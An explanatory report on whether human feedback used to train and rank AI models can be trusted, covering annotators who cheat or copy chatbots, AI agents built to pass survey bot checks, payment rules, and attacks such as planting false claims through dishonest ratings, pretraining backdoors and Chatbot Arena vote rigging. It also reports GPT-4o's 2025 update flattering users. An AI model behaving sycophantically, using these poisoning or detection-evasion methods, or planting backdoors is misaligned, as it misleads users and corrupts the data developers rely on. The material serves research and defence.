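Random checks are better at finding false reports than missed offenders. Checking 200 randomly chosen reports about each group, or all 198 for group A, would show that about half of those about group A are true, compared with a fifth of those about group B. This implies about 100 correctly reported offenders in each group, so a small check removes the false difference between them. But unreported offenders are only 1% of each group, so a random sample of 250 people would include only two or three. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same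 problem with software that classifies job advertisements. If 13% of advertisements belong in a category and the software misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 contains about 18 misses, spread over ten subgroups. If people in one group protect their neighbours from the authorities, checking only the reports won't reveal it.

Even a large sample lets the receiver correct only averages, not individual labels. The receiver may learn that 80% of the reports about group B are false without learning which ones. The receiver also has to know which groups to compare. If landlords falsely report tenants they want to evict, and the data don't show who each tenant's landlord is, correcting scores by neighbourhood will still leave those tenants' scores too high.

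The checks must also be independent of the reports. In the study of recommenders, the form people used to verify the answers also showed the AI's verdict, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. An investigator who reads an accusation first, or interviews the same hostile neighbours, could repeat the reporter's error. The estimates can also go out of date when reporters' incentives change, as they did in Soria in 1500.

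Random checks also mean investigating people whom nobody has accused. That may be acceptable when checking posts on a social network, but it is much harder to justify when investigating families at home. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, inspectors visit some factories without a complaint. Those visits would also supply a verified sample if the inspectors chose the factories at random.

Some reports can't be verified, such as one about a remark that only one witness heard. Even a rater's real opinion may not be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some inconsistencies in people's ratings depend systematically on the wording and the type of content, so averaging more ratings may not remove them.

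## Do paid annotators misreport, and can payment rules make them honest?

Some paid annotators misreport. In the best-documented cases, they do it to save time or earn more money, not to change the model. Payment rules can make careful work worth the effort if annotators answer independently. These rules fail when annotators copy from the same source, or when someone gains more from a false answer than the job pays.

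### What the pay rewards

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific are websites where companies and researchers hire people for small online tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered MTurk workers $1 in June 2023 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They expected this to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into a chatbot and finished in one minute would have made $60 an hour.

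Companies also reward agreement. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The researchers described the model as trained on their own preferences, so the test suited their purpose. But applicants who disagreed with the researchers had a better chance of being hired if they guessed the researchers' opinions instead of giving their own.

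Rejecting labels that disagree with the majority has a similar effect. If 80% of annotators find a joke harmless, someone who finds it offensive is more likely to get paid by calling it harmless. As with rewarded informers, the people collecting the labels then mostly get the answers they already expected.

Annotators often have little job security. Eastern Eye reports that some contractors for Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, described uneven earnings and projects that could end without notice. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) describes better hourly pay, but also chaotic scheduling and poorly explained dismissals. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives annotators no reason to think hard about each answer.

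### Annotators who use chatbots

Veselovsky and his colleagues received 46 summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it labelled between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. They also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labelled all five summaries written without pasting as human. The sample was small, however, and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

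Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues soon followed with a larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model for the same kind of summary, then tried to discourage this among 720 others. With no restrictions, the estimated rate was 28%. Asking workers directly not to use a chatbot lowered it to 24%, and also showing the abstract as an image, to prevent copying, lowered it to 16%. Of 31 workers who showed strong evidence of using a chatbot, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

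The machine-written summaries were much more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the essential keywords (40%, compared with 31%). Veselovsky and colleagues therefore warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating. A company that wants a good summary may be happy with one written by a chatbot, but if it paid to learn what people prefer, it has received a chatbot's judgement instead of a person's.

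Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to use qualified specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors instead submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT, according to internal documents obtained by *Inc.* magazine and summarised by Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Former contractors said that many of these contributors still got paid, and that some who were caught returned by disguising their location. One former manager described receiving 800 spammers in a single batch.

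A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company removed spam before delivering data to customers. The published account gives no figures for the share of bad work or how much of it reached Google, so it shows that supervision failed but not how much the bad work harmed a model.

Checking a worker's qualifications may not help if someone else does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including accounts on Scale's platform Outlier. The researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling MTurk identities on Facebook. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he also found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the survey money.

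### Can software pose as the annotator?

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can now replace the worker completely. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that filled in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The agent had an invented age, income and education, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. Westwood gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 98% of tasks that few people could do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

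Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identity and monitors behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that an agent could pass the tests but did not show that many agents were earning money this way.

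A later study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged answers were so poor that the lead author, Andrew Gordon, attributed them to old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood pointed out that outsiders couldn't examine Prolific's detection tool.

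The best estimates so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans fail. Five tests worked well. One measured typing patterns, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions without human help failed at least one. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting text or looking up answers.

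None of these studies examined annotators comparing chatbot answers for a reward model. Such a comparison may take a single click, which leaves no writing or typing to analyse. Using a chatbot to make the comparison would save less time than using one to write a summary, but would be harder to detect.

### Carelessness and unsettled opinions

An annotator can also give worthless answers without cheating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compares ratings that the same person gave to very similar material in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms.

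In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two exchanges were identical. When a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help, one annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any real opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 points and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four looked like confusion about the task, such as careless reading. These proportions cover only the inconsistent ratings and depend on how the researchers read each case.

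Ratings also varied with wording. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Among pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These errors didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, because someone who rates nearly everything 95 will look very consistent, so the filter may remove lenient people as well as unreliable ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

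Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, because the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear cases reliably.

Showing annotators some items twice can help a company distinguish careless annotators from honest ones with unsettled opinions. Careless annotators tend to be inconsistent even on obvious questions, while honest ones with unsettled opinions are inconsistent mainly on contested questions. Someone who copies a chatbot's answers or lies for a purpose may be consistent throughout, in which case repeated items won't expose them. A bonus can make a careless annotator read more closely, but it can't give an honest annotator a stable opinion on a question where they have none.

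### Test questions with known answers

A more direct check is to mix in golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapted them to comparisons of chatbot answers, where many questions have no clearly correct choice. They argue that a good test question needs a nearly certain answer and must look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they selected the comparisons about which a reward model was most confident. Within the most confident tenth, human annotators agreed with the model more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets.

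The researchers then tested the idea on 90 Prolific workers. Some received golden questions of this kind, and others received obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". In each group, the researchers compared workers who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining work was larger for the realistic questions, so these identified good annotators better.

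If a company pays a bonus to every annotator who gets enough test questions right, annotators may do only enough to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 20 test questions, an annotator who gets 85% of answers right still fails about one time in six, and so has reason to be more careful. With 1,000 test questions, that annotator almost never fails and gains almost nothing by improving. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If annotators' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of test questions, *n*. Because annotators adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

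Golden questions are weakest against people who understand how they work. If there are only a few, annotators can learn to recognise them. A chatbot may also pass easily, because the answers are ones that an existing model predicts with high confidence. Someone who wants to lie about one subject can answer everything else honestly and still earn the bonus.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

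In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess about those answers, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater is right. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same ten posts "harmful" or "fine". All three agree on three posts. Ben is outvoted on three others, Cal on another three, and Ana on one. If the majority is right on every post, Ana's accuracy is 90%, and Ben's and Cal's are 70%.

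Ana called the last post harmful, while Ben and Cal called it fine. If it really is harmful, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is fine, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Assuming that harmful and fine posts are equally common, the probability that the post is harmful is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%. The method now sides with Ana against the majority. Doing the same for the other posts gives:

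| Posts | Outvoted rater | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nobody | 98% |
| 3 | Ben | 90% |
| 3 | Cal | 90% |
| 1 | Ana | 38% |

The method then re-estimates each rater's accuracy from these probabilities. Ana's expected number of correct answers is 3 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.90 + 0.62, or about 9 out of 10. Ben and Cal each fall to 63%. With these figures, the chance that Ana was right about the last post rises to 75%. Further rounds would slowly push her estimated accuracy towards 100%, which ten posts are far too few to justify. In practice, the method needs much more data. The full version also estimates separately how often each rater misses harmful posts and how often they wrongly flag fine ones.

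The method assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose four of the ten posts are harmful and Ana labels all ten correctly, but Ben and Cal agree to call everything fine so they can finish early. The majority vote is then "fine" on every post, so the method estimates that Ben and Cal are always right and that Ana is right 60% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't change this, because the two apparently perfect raters outweigh Ana whenever they disagree with her. A company that used these estimates to dismiss its least accurate rater would dismiss Ana, the only honest one.

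### Paying for agreement that isn't automatic

Peer prediction also compares people's answers, but uses the comparison to set their pay. The simplest rule pays two raters whenever they agree. If 80% of posts are fine, a rater who always answers "fine" without reading them gets paid 80% of the time when the other rater is honest and accurate. If both raters do this, they get paid every time.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed subtracting from a rater's score the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version of their rule, a rater gains a point if their answer on a shared post matches the other rater's, and loses a point if that same answer matches the other rater's answer on an unrelated post.

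Suppose 20% of posts are harmful and the other rater is always right. An honest, accurate rater agrees with the other rater on every shared post. On unrelated posts, both answer "harmful" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "fine" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they match 68% of the time. The honest rater's average score is the match rate on shared posts minus the match rate on unrelated posts, or 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A rater who always answers "fine" matches 80% of the time on both shared and unrelated posts, for an average of 0. Guessing at random also earns 0, and reversing every answer earns −0.32.

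If a proportion *p* of posts is harmful, and the rater misses a share *a* of the harmful posts and wrongly flags a share *b* of the fine ones, the average score is

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a* − *b*)

The last factor also measures how informative the reports are for training a model, so this rule pays people for what the developer needs. A rater with a 10% rate of each kind of error earns 0.256 and can raise this to 0.32 by being more careful.

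Under this formula, raters also have less reason to read carefully when harmful posts are rare, though rare, serious harms are often the ones the company most wants them to notice. If only 1% of posts are harmful, perfect accuracy earns about 0.02, so the company would have to pay about 16 times as much per point to give raters the same incentive.

The reward for care also depends on the other rater. If the other rater always answers "fine", even an honest rater earns 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, truthful work is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by doing otherwise if everyone else is careful and truthful. This guarantee doesn't cover a careful rater whose colleagues answer without reading.

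All these scores are averages. On a single post, the rater who always answers "fine" has a 16% chance of gaining a point and a 16% chance of losing one, so they could easily do well by luck over a short job. The problem may be worse if a company pays a fixed bonus for reaching a certain score, because people may then care more about their chance of reaching it than about their average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, observe that without strong assumptions, no existing rule guarantees honesty under all such payment schemes. They propose a rule that does for questions with two possible answers.

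Developers can apply the same principle to models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a method that trains and evaluates language models by scoring an answer higher if it helps a judge predict another model's answer.

### A truth serum for opinions

When people honestly disagree, paying for agreement can punish someone with an unusual opinion. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to avoid this by asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. People earn money for an answer that is more common than predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

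For example, people might predict on average that 20% of respondents will call a joke offensive, but 30% do. Each person who called it offensive scores the natural logarithm of 0.3/0.2, about 0.41. Those who called it harmless score the logarithm of 0.7/0.8, about −0.13. The full rule uses a geometric average of the predictions and adds a separate payment for predicting accurately.

The scoring rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the joke offensive will usually expect more people to be offended than someone who doesn't. The offended person should therefore expect "offensive" to be more common than the average prediction, which makes it the answer with the best expected score.

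Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under his Bayesian truth serum if there are enough respondents and they start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be. Both conditions are hard to meet when two or three annotators from different countries judge each answer. The serum also makes every question longer, and it can't elicit a truthful opinion about a greeting from people who don't have one.

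### Collusion, with or without a plan

Raters can defeat the agreement rule if they coordinate on something other than the truth. Suppose half of the posts have more than 50 words, and two raters agree to call exactly those posts harmful. They match on every shared post and on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 0.5 per post, compared with 0.32 for honest answers. They also do less work, because counting words is easier than judging harm.

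Two raters who don't know each other will often give the same answers if both use the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company also put the questions to a chatbot, then calculate the agreement score separately for each group of questions that its chatbot answered the same way. Among the posts that this chatbot calls fine, a rater who copied a similar chatbot will have called nearly all of them fine, so the points for agreement and the deductions roughly cancel. Raters who read the posts themselves will sometimes notice the same harmful post that the chatbot missed, and earn points for agreeing on it.

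The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the human raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats, making up as many as a fifth of all raters, copied GPT-4, while others guessed or almost always gave the most common answer. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen human scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat (50% would be chance). The Dawid–Skene method averaged 68% and the ordinary agreement rule 70%, but in the worst tenth of trials both fell to 43% or less, meaning the cheats usually outscored the humans. The new method averaged 85% and stayed at 77% or above in nine trials out of ten.

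This works best if the company uses the same model as the cheats. When Zhang and colleagues used a different model, the cheats' answers often still matched human answers more than chance would explain. The method also assumes fairly simple cheating. Someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer could, in theory, score higher than an honest rater. Zhang and colleagues also counted all the original human raters as honest, because nobody knew which of them had cheated.

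Showing annotators overlapping but different sets of questions, and never telling them who else will answer, makes deliberate collusion harder. Annotators can still get their answers from the same chatbot, and to detect that, a company needs some answers that it has checked independently.

### When the outcome is worth more than the fee

All of these payment rules assume that the rater wants only money from the job and would rather not work hard for it. Suppose the agreement rule pays $1 per point, and a rater knows that a post is harmful. Calling it harmful earns $0.80 on average, because the rater gains $1 for matching the other rater but has a 20% chance of losing $1 for matching on an unrelated post. Calling it fine loses $0.80 on average. Lying therefore costs the rater $1.60, so a rater who gains more than that from keeping the post online does better by lying.

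The company could pay more, but to deter someone with $100 at stake, it would have to pay $62.50 per point, and honest raters would then earn an average of $20 per post. It would have to offer this to everyone on every post, because it doesn't know who has a stake in which one. A cheaper option is to ask several people about each post, so that one false answer is less likely to decide the outcome and is worth less to the liar. This doesn't help much if the liar controls several accounts.

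The survey experiments show how much motive matters. An expert who knew all the detection tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues built an agent that passed every test it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1, so no one would use it to earn a living. But someone who wanted to change the survey's result might be willing to pay $6.23. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents could have changed which candidate appeared to lead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

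A rater who wants to steer a model is in the same position, and removing the incentive for that kind of lie requires changing the training method as well as the pay. Ordinary users aren't paid, so a company has no fee to withhold from them. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with improper requests, and those users wanted the answers rather than payment.

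## Can users change a chatbot by rating its answers dishonestly?

Users' ratings helped change ChatGPT in April 2025 without those users conspiring or needing to lie. Researchers have since trained small language models on simulated ratings to test the effect of deliberate dishonesty. The models strongly favored false claims when choosing between two prepared answers, but mostly didn't make those claims when answering freely.

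### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

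OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

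Giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings can push a model towards flattery even if nobody rates anything differently. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 1 point more than flattery, and the thumbs signal gives flattery 2 points more than criticism. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, criticism scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, flattery scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

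Users clicked thumbs-up on answers they liked, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they rated answers dishonestly. Someone can sincerely enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and still lose money on it a year later. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

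OpenAI missed the problem before the launch partly because its tests also relied on user ratings. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, and measures such as their thumbs ratings were good. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on this test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

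OpenAI did not publish the weights or measure the effect of the thumbs data separately from the other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It is still good evidence that sincere ratings can contribute to a change across a whole product.

### What a heart or a complaint tells a developer

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured the effect of giving ratings more weight. They trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, from users. They then trained three versions of a language model, giving the reward for predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

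In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts than to the version trained without them, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3. But the predicted helpfulness of the answers fell as the weight rose, and both versions trained on hearts did worse on safety and took on a more "bubbly" tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model could start ending its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

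A small group of dishonest users could have a lot of influence because hearts are rare. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so Han and colleagues selected their training data to make messages with hearts 10% of the examples. This gave each message with a heart about 110 times as much weight as a message without one. Dishonest users who left 1 in every 100 hearts would supply 1% of the positive examples while reacting to only 1 in every 100,000 messages.

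Developers can also learn from what people write in reply to an answer, but they first have to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues, who found users praising chatbots for breaking safety rules, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Complaints, corrections and rephrased requests were common later in a conversation, while praise was rare. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. This method would introduce many errors even if every user were sincere.

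Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid answers that had drawn complaints. On WildBench, a set of long and complex requests, the results depended on the model and the source of the training conversations. Training on one source lowered the first model's score from 26.0 to 21.3 and hardly changed the second's. Training on the other lowered the first model's score slightly, to 24.3, and raised the second's from −19.0 to 11.7.

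The researchers then had a stronger model rewrite the disputed answers, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the new versions. Training on rewrites made with the complaint led to better scores on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse scores on WildBench in all four. Even when users say what is wrong with an answer, training on their complaints may not make the model better at other tasks.

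### Planting a false claim

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked what a user could achieve by rating answers dishonestly. Their hypothetical attacker has an ordinary account and can send messages and rate answers, but cannot edit answers or add anything directly to the training data. The attacker can therefore promote a false claim only if the model sometimes produces it.

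The researchers simulated the ratings and trained open models that are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). In the standard experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) came from the attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The main training method, KTO, uses individual likes and dislikes instead of comparisons between answers.

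| Test after training | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two statements about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) |
| Choosing between true and false financial news | 81% (34% without malicious examples) |
| The same choice, with 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones | 73% (34% without malicious examples) |
| Choosing between secure and insecure code | 53% |
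| Writing code freely | 60% |
| Answering freely about the animal or the news, with up to 2,000 malicious examples | little or no effect |
| Answering freely, with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 | 16% |

The high figures for the animal and the news come from questions that included the false claim. Random guessing would select it half the time, so 51% means that the model no longer strongly favored the truth, not that it consistently chose the false claim. Chatbot users usually ask open questions. On open questions about these two subjects, the model reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of the training examples were malicious. The 16% in the last row came from a preliminary experiment in which half of the examples were malicious, a share that is hard to imagine in a popular product.

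The result for code is more worrying because it did appear in free answers, where the model often wrote working programs that did not check the identity of the website they connected to. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact that contradicts its knowledge. This would explain the difference, although three subjects are too few to establish a rule.

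The researchers also repeated the experiment on the invented animal with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers. They reported an effect of 11% on forced-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to their main results, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The results suggest that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but that its size depends heavily on the training method.

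General ability hardly changed in any of these experiments. In the invented-animal experiment, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the attack.

Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to produce the kind of false statement the attack needs in 43% of attempts, which suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily block the first step. But they did not train any commercial system, and they couldn't test whether a company would use the attacker's ratings or what safeguards it might have. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden manipulation of AI models, also warns that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour by giving thumbs-up ratings to biased or extremist answers. It presents this as a possible attack, not one that anybody has carried out.

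### Why the number of false examples can matter more than their share

Millions of honest ratings can outweigh a few hundred dishonest ones if they concern the same question. Suppose 10,000 people compare the same two answers and 73% prefer A. If 200 of A's supporters dishonestly choose B, A's share falls only to 71%, so the model still learns that A is better.

But suppose the same 200 people rate answers about an animal nobody else has asked about. They will all prefer the false claim, and 10,000 honest ratings of cooking tips and cover letters will do little to offset their ratings. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results on financial news, where success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples. Those examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about something else.

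Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

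The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the diluting effect of the extra text.

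They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the training that follows. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many malicious examples when the ordinary data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This held for both Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

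These results don't mean that 250 false thumbs-up ratings could corrupt a chatbot. Souly and colleagues wrote the malicious examples themselves, while a user can only rate what the model produces. Their backdoors also depended on unusual phrases, so almost nothing in ordinary text counteracted them. Honest ratings would probably do more to counteract a false claim about a subject that many people ask about.

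Backdoors may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through. A later study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), examines whether text that outsiders plant on web pages gets through the crawling and filtering that produce training data. It also reports effects on models further trained to follow instructions.

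### Rigging a leaderboard

Dishonest ratings can also affect which chatbots people choose. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and ranks the models. A high rank gives a model valuable publicity. The conversations can also become training data, and one of the two datasets Liu and colleagues used came from this site.

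In January 2025 two groups of researchers published simulations of vote rigging, based on about 1.7 million real votes. The names of the models are hidden until after the vote, so a cheat first has to recognise the model they want to promote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could do this from the answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models. They then estimated how many false votes a cheat would need:

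| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of conversations is much larger because the site picks models at random, so the targeted model rarely appears. Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings.

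Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy. Because the formula fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models can help the favourite, for example by lowering the score of a close rival, so a cheat can use every conversation. With 20,000 votes, this raised six test models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places for voting only when the favourite appeared. Min and colleagues count every conversation as a vote, so their 20,000 is comparable to the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

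Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, repeated such attacks on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes. With up to 10,000, some models rose by as many as 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, unlike the number of documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Honest votes dilute false ones because both affect the same scores. The Arena's main leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, which should make it much harder to rig than the smaller ones for coding or search.

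Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to cheat without casting false votes. The model Reka Core was unusually good in Hungarian compared with its rivals. When the researchers added Hungarian comparisons, with votes that matched real users' preferences, it rose from 33rd place to 18th. Checking whether voters are sincere won't stop this, because the votes reflect real preferences. The organisers could instead give each language or topic a fixed weight, but they would have to guess which categories a cheat might use.

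Rankings can be fragile even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in every 100,000, can change which models are at the top if those votes are carefully chosen. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) finds that changing fewer than 1% of comparisons substantially affected the rankings in all seven of its datasets. When two models have nearly equal scores, a small difference in votes decides their order, so moving up one place may reflect little difference in quality.

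### How well do the defences work?

Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots when Huang and colleagues contacted it, and it worked with them to add more, including logins and tests to tell humans from software. They estimated that rigging the ranking without any protection would cost about $440, mostly to build software that recognises the chatbot being promoted. If the site refused to count repeated questions, each new question would add about $2.20. At that price, the 45,000 conversations needed to move a chatbot from second place to first would cost about $99,000. A company whose sales depend on its rank would perhaps still pay that, though a hobbyist would not.

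The organisers can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Cheats who vote at random whenever their favourite chatbot is absent are easy to spot, but one who follows the published ranking in those conversations can look like a typical user. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies its errors. Larger alterations catch more cheats but make the leaderboard less accurate.

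Another option is to discard surprising votes. Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignores a vote for the weaker model if the stronger one's expected chance of winning is above a set threshold. Even at the strictest threshold, 70%, their two best manipulation strategies raised a model by 6 and 7 places. The filter also removes honest votes: if model A normally beats model B in 75% of comparisons, a 70% threshold deletes every vote for B over A, including those from the quarter of users who really prefer B.

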